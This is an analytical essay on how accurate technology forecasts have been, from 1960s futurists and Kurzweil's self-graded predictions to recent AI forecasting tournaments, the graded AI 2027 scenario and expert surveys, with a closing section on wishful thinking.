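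Albright suggests that forecasts about computing and communications did better because the equipment had, by 1967, been getting visibly and steadily cheaper and more capable. Falling costs let more people use and improve the technology, which kept costs falling. A forecaster who assumed that this would continue got most of the details right without foreseeing any particular invention. Forecasts about hibernation had no such trend to follow. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the difference "far from obvious".

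Mullins's data are only weak evidence that extending trends works better than asking experts. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from asking experts 16%, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, and the trend forecasts came from only three documents, on space, cities and farming. The gap may exist only because the RAND report was bad or its subjects were harder to forecast. Some of the report's failures were odd, such as its prediction that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, when the bazooka had existed since 1942.

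Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but that the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. For someone weighing a claim like "fusion power by 2035", this suggests asking a plasma physicist whether the design can work and looking elsewhere for the date.

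Simple statistical models can do surprisingly well at estimating the uncertainty in long-range forecasts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six such models on ten economic measures from many countries. For measures that tend to return to an average, such as growth in income per person, a simple model gave reasonably well-calibrated ranges both 10 and 25 years ahead. For measures that drift without returning to an average, such as interest rates, assuming no change and widening the range with time was enough at 10 years. No model did well at 50 years. Simple models using only past economic data gave better-calibrated ranges for a decade ahead than finance chiefs gave for the next year's share prices.

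Extrapolation goes wrong when the forecaster misreads the trend. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, fast enough that people's remaining years would stop shrinking. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up. A simple graph of life expectancy would have suggested steady or slowing growth.

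A forecast can also go wrong when the forecaster reads a trend correctly but then infers something the trend doesn't support. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead. Extending a cost curve can forecast cost, but it doesn't show what people will do at that cost.

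Extending a trend is a good method when the measure being forecast has a long record. Solar panels have been sold for decades, so a forecaster can extend their price trend. Fusion electricity has no price history because none has been sold, so a forecaster can at most extend a related measure, such as the energy released in experiments, and then argue separately that a power plant will follow.

### Grading one person's predictions

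The studies so far mixed many forecasters together. Grading individuals turns out to be more contentious, even when everybody agrees about what happened.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people who talk like this about the future have usually been wrong. To check, Karnofsky asked Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction. Arb left out the fiction and used only essays, books and interviews. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

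| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous | Share right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly float a foot or two above the road. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up Arb's view that the three writers' predictive performance was not great but not terrible.

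Choosing writers who were famous for something other than forecasting was a clever way to avoid selecting people because their predictions had come true. But most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in the average date for the same writer. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were about what technology could do, were hard to foresee at the time and had a definite date. These are the most similar to a claim that fusion or AGI will arrive by a given year, but they are a very small sample. Of the 25, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous.

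The grades also depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and grade the predictions in one Asimov article using Arb's scale. Ten of the extracted predictions matched Arb's, and the model gave seven of them the same grade as Arb, even after Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring its grades closer to Arb's.

### Kurzweil's 86%

The most heated argument about grading concerns the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of those for 2009. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* gives the totals as 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% that admirers often quote combines the first two groups.

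Kurzweil also graded the same book when it was divided into 108 predictions instead of 147. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of the 108 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. That gave a success rate of 94%, eight points higher than with 147 predictions, although the book and the grader were the same. Other futurists who graded themselves also reported higher success rates than outside graders have usually found. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, one such self-assessment, found 66% of an earlier set of forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct.

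For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to independently grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. According to Karnofsky's summary, they rated about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In a follow-up on the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated 52% outright false, and the false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. The grading had weaknesses, since volunteers skipped predictions as they liked and many came from one online forum.

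In the harshest assessment of Kurzweil's predictions, a software engineer judged each one on Wikipedia's list strictly as written and counted 4 out of 59 (7%) as correct. The engineer noted that the successes tended to be dull, such as the prediction that no global economic collapse would occur by 2019.

The 86% and 7% are grades for different lists of predictions, so the difference between them doesn't mean that anyone cheated. Kurzweil's list covers only 2009, while Wikipedia's also includes predictions for 2019, which the volunteers, too, judged much less accurate. It is fairer to compare Kurzweil's 86% with the volunteers' roughly even split, since both are for 2009, though the gap is still large.

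In Wikipedia's wording, one of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was that cables "are disappearing" and computer accessories communicate wirelessly. The engineer marked it wrong because, even in 2022, cables had not come close to disappearing. But "are disappearing" could also mean that there were fewer cables each year. Readers of *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier post on the same forum, argued over which devices to count. One thought it absurd to include the microphone inside a mobile phone, since no user would say that it has a cable, and wondered whether wired gaming headsets outnumbered wireless ones.

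Kurzweil's list for 2019 helps to clarify what he meant by the earlier prediction. He expected cables between computers and their accessories to be "almost completely" gone by 2019, so 2009 was presumably a halfway stage. On that reading, the 2009 prediction deserves at least partial credit, and the 2019 one was wrong. Few graders have time to make this kind of comparison for 147 predictions, and a grader who already likes or dislikes the forecaster can easily choose a reading that fits that opinion.

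A reader of Armstrong's results listed other reasons for the gap, none of which requires bad faith. Volunteers may not know how advanced the newest technology is, Kurzweil may think it is more advanced and widespread than it is, and the two sides may split the text into predictions differently.

### Too soon and too late

Some predictions were wrong however they are interpreted. Kurzweil expected driverless cars on the highways by 2009 and a legal ban on unassisted driving there by 2019. He also expected computer chips in 2019 to consist mainly of three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes. In 1960, Clarke imagined that factories running on cheap fusion power might be extracting metals from the sea before the end of the century, though he qualified this with "perhaps".

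Confident dismissals have failed too. The best known is Rutherford's remark about atomic power. More recently, Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, had excellent information about the industry but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining a significant share of the market.

Forecasts of space travel have been both too cautious and too optimistic, and the first error led to the second. Around 1980, the physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier futurists had badly underestimated how soon people would reach space. He resolved not to repeat their mistake and predicted that there would be many space colonies by about 2010.

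Forecasters who miss a date often move it later. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020) describes how the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook showed the Soviet economy overtaking the American one. Each new edition moved the date further into the future, and by 1980 it was between 2002 and 2012. The textbook never mentioned the earlier failures. Kurzweil's date for unlimited life expectancy moved 18 years in 15 years, from 2011 in a 2001 forecast to 2029 in a 2016 forecast.

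Repeated forecasts also make a success rate harder to interpret. Suppose somebody forecasts every year from 1955 that fusion power will arrive within 20 years, and the first plant opens in 2035. The 60 forecasts made before 2015 are wrong and the next 20 are right, for a success rate of 25%. A sceptic who says "not within 20 years" every year is right 75% of the time, but is wrong throughout the last 20 years, when being right would have been most useful.

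### A base rate for "within N years"

The studies support at best a rough range for how often such claims come true. About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's innovations arrived by the stated date, and between 37% and 44% of the three writers' predictions came true, depending on how one treats the ambiguous ones. But most of these were single inventions or modest changes, while a transformative technology usually needs several things to go right. If it needs three, each with an independent 45% chance, the chance of all three is about 9%. That is probably too low, since success with one often helps with the next and there may be more than one route to the technology.

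The time people have already waited for a technology gives another estimate. If they have waited *T* years for a technology that will eventually arrive, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total wait, the chance that it arrives within the next *N* years is *N*/(*N* + *T*). Counted from Bhabha's 1955 speech, the wait for fusion power has lasted 71 years, so the chance that it arrives in the next 20 years is 20/91, or about 22%. This estimate is only a starting point because it ignores everything else known about fusion, including the recent investment.

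If someone with no track record to check claims that a transformative technology will arrive within a decade or two, a starting probability between about 10% and 40% seems reasonable. A forecast of 90% or 1% needs a good deal of specific evidence to support it.

The range is wide because the evidence is poor, and more studies of the same kind would not narrow it much. People kept and reread old forecasts largely because the forecasts, or their authors, were famous. Mullins could not establish the outcome for 43% of the usable forecasts, and those may have been more or less accurate than the rest. Mullins also treated any forecast with a probability of 60% or more as a "yes", so the results cannot show whether a stated 60% should have been 40%.

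The studies also contain very little evidence about sceptical forecasts, so we know much less about how often "not soon" turns out wrong. None of Mullins's forecasts said that something would *not* happen before a given date. Kott and Perconti's list has a few that did, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020. But they did not try to count the technologies that arrived without anybody on their list predicting them, though they regard such a miss as just as serious as a false alarm.

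Hardly any of the forecasts concern a change on the scale of electricity or farming. There have been too few such changes for even careful grading to produce a reliable accuracy rate.

The evidence is thin enough that people can read it very differently. Karnofsky reads it fairly favourably. In his view, people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, and sounding too sure is a separate failing. Asimov and the others were guessing off the cuff, whereas modern forecasters of advanced AI gather evidence, consider objections and state probabilities, so he thinks they should do better. Even if they only match Asimov, he thinks that is enough to take them seriously.

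The engineer who gave Kurzweil 7% graded several other well-known futurists, and none scored above 10%. On this view, Karnofsky reaches 40–50% by counting near misses as correct, and some of the statements that Arb marked right said only that something "may well" happen. Stating probabilities helps only if they come from understanding the subject. The people who did well in the engineer's review, including a programmer who got about half of a set of 2004 predictions right, knew their own industry in detail. But the engineer had picked them from memory because they had good records, so their results don't show how often detailed knowledge leads to accurate forecasts.

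The strict reading is the right one for judging confidence, because someone who gives a technology a 90% chance by 2035 is claiming that the technology itself will arrive by then. Near misses don't count as successes. Karnofsky asks whether such forecasts deserve any attention, and a much lower success rate is enough to justify that. A government that thought a technology had even a 20% chance of transforming the economy within 15 years would have good reason to start preparing.

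## The record of forecasts about AI

AI researchers made confident forecasts almost as soon as their field existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

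In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Because most of the dates had not yet passed, this similarity can't show that experts were no more accurate than the public, though an article on Breezy Scroll cites research from that year as showing this. The comparison was also faulty. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording whether they were experts, and both men agreed.

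There is better evidence that forecasters tend to say "about twenty years", though Sarma and colleagues leave open whether recent surveys continue the habit. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 2061, 45 years away. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, 24 years away. The newer forecast fits the old pattern, but the median date moved 14 years earlier in seven years, when a habit of always saying "twenty years" would have moved it seven years later.

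Some of that movement may come from differences in who answered and what they were asked. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts a similar question in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the typical answer was already a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050.

Nobody can grade those dates yet. But since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts about AI's near future with probabilities and deadlines, and many have now resolved.

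### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants formed two groups, which *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes as superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

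Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four concerned results in AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
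| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. On average, the superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% chance, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

If the four results were independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But anything that improved language models generally made all four results more likely, so the results in the table are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

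Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where their higher expectations made their forecasts less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

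Specialists and outsiders were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. But the results on individual questions suggest that specialists expected more from new technology, which made them more accurate than outsiders about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

Participants were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

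Months of debate changed few minds. At the end, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the short-term questions to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

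That test could not have revealed much, because only a handful of the 38 questions concerned AI and someone who expected little change would have done well on most of the rest. A participant could therefore get a good score without understanding the technology whose dangers they were estimating. The risk estimates may also be unstable. In another of the institute's surveys, switching from percentages to a "1 in X" format changed the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

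More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for a single year

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

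Their median forecasts of test scores were good:

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using an ordinary computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

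While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents who answered after the announcement had an advantage, because they could base their forecasts on much higher scores than earlier respondents had seen.

The least accurate forecasts were about hacking. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but some of those who did thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. Others said the test was hard but did not extrapolate from the trend in its scores.

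Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone on.

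The forecasts of revenue were much worse. The median respondent expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. If respondents would have applied the same multiple to the correct figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the outdated figure would explain about 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in one year, which hardly anyone expected.

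But respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median respondent thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. A few respondents had forecast more than 5%, some because they expected AI to take jobs quickly enough to alarm voters.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's small advantage could easily be chance. This makes sense if they disagree about what the tests mean, which a good record of forecasting scores can't settle. For example, two people can agree that a model will score 80% next year, while one thinks this brings human-level machines close and the other thinks the test leaves out most of what makes work difficult.

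### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario gives dates for many of its details, and in February 2026 two of its authors graded the part about 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

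The 65% depends on some debatable choices. It was calculated by averaging within categories before combining them, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, or 84% using the median.

They also had to decide which version of their forecast to grade, because the scenario's graph of the length of software tasks AI would be able to complete contained an error. Actual progress ran at 66% of the pace in the published graph and 104% of the pace in a typical run of their own model. A strict grader would use the published graph.

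Some of the scenario's predictions are easier to check. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, up from 72%, but the best system scored 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and actual revenue reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the authors now think the lead was at most two months.

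In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Progress had probably sped up, but the project also dropped the predictions about tests in mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and about computing power in late 2025. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, and some of the increase may come from removing failed predictions.

The same update reports several wrong predictions about people and governments. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. The scenario's leading company is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but the authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against current AI agents. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, as it had been for the AI Digest respondents.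 They wonder whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters have a motive to question a measure after their prediction about it has failed.

The authors were open about their errors, but they graded their own forecasts. A tracker with no connection to them follows 53 of the scenario's claims. In spring 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track and 4 as behind, and left the other 22 without a clear verdict. It also showed warnings about security coming true earlier than the predicted gains in ability. In the scenario, AI becomes able to find large numbers of unknown software flaws by itself in early 2027, and this happened about a year early. The tracker's results broadly agree with the authors' view, but they are not fully independent, because the tracker uses the authors'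 grades as one of its reference points.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved their dates for advanced AI in both directions. They moved them later during 2025. Then in spring 2026, according to the project, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. People who want to protect a belief usually move their dates in only one direction, as Samuelson's textbook did in its forecasts of the Soviet economy.

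### Experts overtaken by events

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its expert panel, LEAP, to have a broader membership than the AI Digest survey. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The typical expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

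Experts usually underestimated the pace of AI progress on near-term questions that have resolved or nearly resolved. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. An OpenAI model reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three different ones between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, but progress was still faster than the median expert expected.

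In a later survey, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

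Superforecasters have become less cautious about AI since 2022. In this survey their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts', while the public's was 2037. Their median date for AGI was also slightly earlier than the experts', at 2047 compared with 2050. (Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%.)

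Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares how several groups' forecasts held up over the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd is a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the most mistaken, because both expected progress to be slower than it was. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a listener would have done well to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

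Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could also grade his own forecasts. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than the median expert's 75% for 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcomes look likely to fall within his stated ranges. The other two greatly underestimated the speed of progress.

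He gives two reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up during 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every point gained on a test as an equal amount of progress. When ability improves steadily, a score that rises from 2% to 4% in one period may rise from 10% to 20% in a later period of the same length, so a low score is a poor reason to expect slow progress. This second mistake is easy to avoid and probably common, which would help explain why experts who knew the field well were so far off on tests where AI started near zero.

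Todd's ranking deserves some caution. He already believed in fast progress, so his ranking favours people he agrees with, though he does report his own failures. A more serious problem is that it covers a single 18-month period in which AI moved unusually fast. Almost every question he scores depended on that pace, just as the accuracy of all the finance chiefs who answered in the same quarter depended on the same stock market. Anyone who leaned towards fast progress would have looked skilful in this period, whatever their reasons.

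### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the group's December 2024 survey of AI researchers who had published at leading venues. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.

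On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of them. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether smooth motion can break down had been an open question for about 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A group of 10,000 AI agents found a case in which it does, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that machines can verify.

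The researchers, LEAP's experts and Todd all thought an early solution possible but unlikely. The researchers' median of 2054 does not rule out 2026. If the chance was the same every year, a median 30 years away implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. LEAP's experts had more recent evidence, and in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year on the same assumption. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

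The LEAP experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 12 to 18 months. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. Hassabis had an interest in making the claim, but he also knew things that outsiders didn't, and in this case the experts who gave it some weight did better.

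In October OpenAI released solutions to a large collection of other open problems. The website Proofs and Prompts asked mathematicians for their first reactions and published them in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), where Tim Santens calls one result something "I thought was complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the big news in mid-2025 had been AI matching the world's best high-school students.

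Mathematics may suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check proofs, so a system can make many attempts without a person marking its work. The forecasters knew this in 2024 but were still surprised. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and producing new ideas.

### Company leaders and sceptics under one rule

The heads of AI companies and their best-known critics make the forecasts that most people hear. Being lenient with one side is easy, so the same rule has to apply to both. A forecast is right only if what the speaker described happened by the stated date, so one that came close counts as wrong. A forecast that something would *not* happen is right if it didn't happen by then.

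| Speaker and claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, 2024: AI will be smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Wrong, if "may" counts as a forecast |
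| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025: DeepMind may solve a Millennium problem | July 2026 | Wrong, on the same condition |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist, 2018: no driverless taxis in a big American city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Before 2032 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, January 2025: no AGI this year | End of 2025 | Right |

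AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, gives the same verdict on the claims by Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei. It had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one as a hit, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its label for Hinton's claim, "Radiologists obsolete", goes further than his prediction that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

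These verdicts seem to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic because the Ledger grades whether an event happened on time, while Todd measures how late it was. Hassabis's claim fails under the Ledger's strict rule, but a rival's AI solved a Millennium problem only two months after his deadline. Musk's claim had no such near miss. The delay matters more than the verdict for deciding whether to prepare for a technology. The strict rule is more useful for deciding whether to take a leader's deadline literally, and on this evidence leaders usually miss their deadlines.

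Brooks is the clearest failure on the sceptical side, because he gave a date and a detailed description. The company Waymo opened a service of that kind to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, eight years before he thought it possible. (People do assist the cars remotely when they get stuck, so a reader who thinks "driverless" excludes this could grade him more kindly.)

Marcus correctly forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2025, but a forecast of no AGI within a year has been right every year so far, so he deserves little credit for it. He took a bigger risk in July 2025, when he called a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus gave no probability, but any natural reading of his phrase implies that he thought what happened over the next 16 months was unlikely.

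Many sceptics never gave a date, so they can't be graded this way, but some did say what would change their minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI began to solve the Millennium problems. He complains that some people now deny their earlier doubts and name the next unsolved thing instead. An assessor can check for this wherever the earlier statement survives. If someone named a sign in advance and didn't change their view when it appeared, their view never depended on that sign.

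We can't rank these two sides, or tell whether any speaker was overconfident, from a table of seven famous claims with no numerical probabilities.

### Which way the errors ran

Since 2022, superforecasters, academic experts and the public have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, most strongly in mathematics and programming. The AI Digest respondents came close on most tests when forecasting a single year. Some forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed just as people expected scores to approach the maximum, and company leaders set deadlines that were too early. An assessor who had concluded from the 1960s that AI forecasts always come true late would still have done badly in this period.

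Forecasts of AI's social effects have not all erred in the same direction. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest company in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. Use at work was also slightly higher than forecast. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

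But the people who expected AI to transform politics or employment by now were too early. Voters did not start naming AI as the country's main problem, and China did not merge its laboratories. Todd finds no large effect on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. These changes may have lagged behind spending on AI because they need large numbers of people or whole governments to act differently, while spending needs only a willing customer. This explanation is a guess, since there were only a few questions of each kind.

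A forecaster's record on AI's capabilities is weak evidence of how well they can predict its effects on society, and vice versa. Someone who correctly predicted the models' test scores for 2026 has shown that they understand how fast the models improve. If they also predict that most office jobs will disappear by 2030, they are making a forecast about employers, laws and customers. On those subjects, the people who predicted the technology most accurately have so far tended to expect too much too soon.

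## Telling evidence from wishing and fearing

In the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Voters may have believed what they wanted to believe. But some may have backed Roosevelt because they expected him to win, and others may have heard news that made him look both a better president and a likelier winner. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, warn against treating such correlations as proof of wishful thinking. To show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it, a researcher has to change what people want and see whether their expectations change too.

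AI company leaders may predict that AGI will arrive soon because they need to raise money, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to start AI companies.

### How a wish could raise a probability

A *wishful belief* is a belief based on wanting the outcome rather than on evidence for it. Few people would knowingly hold one. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a reasonable justification for it. *Motivated reasoning* is the process of finding that justification, and people can do it without inventing evidence.

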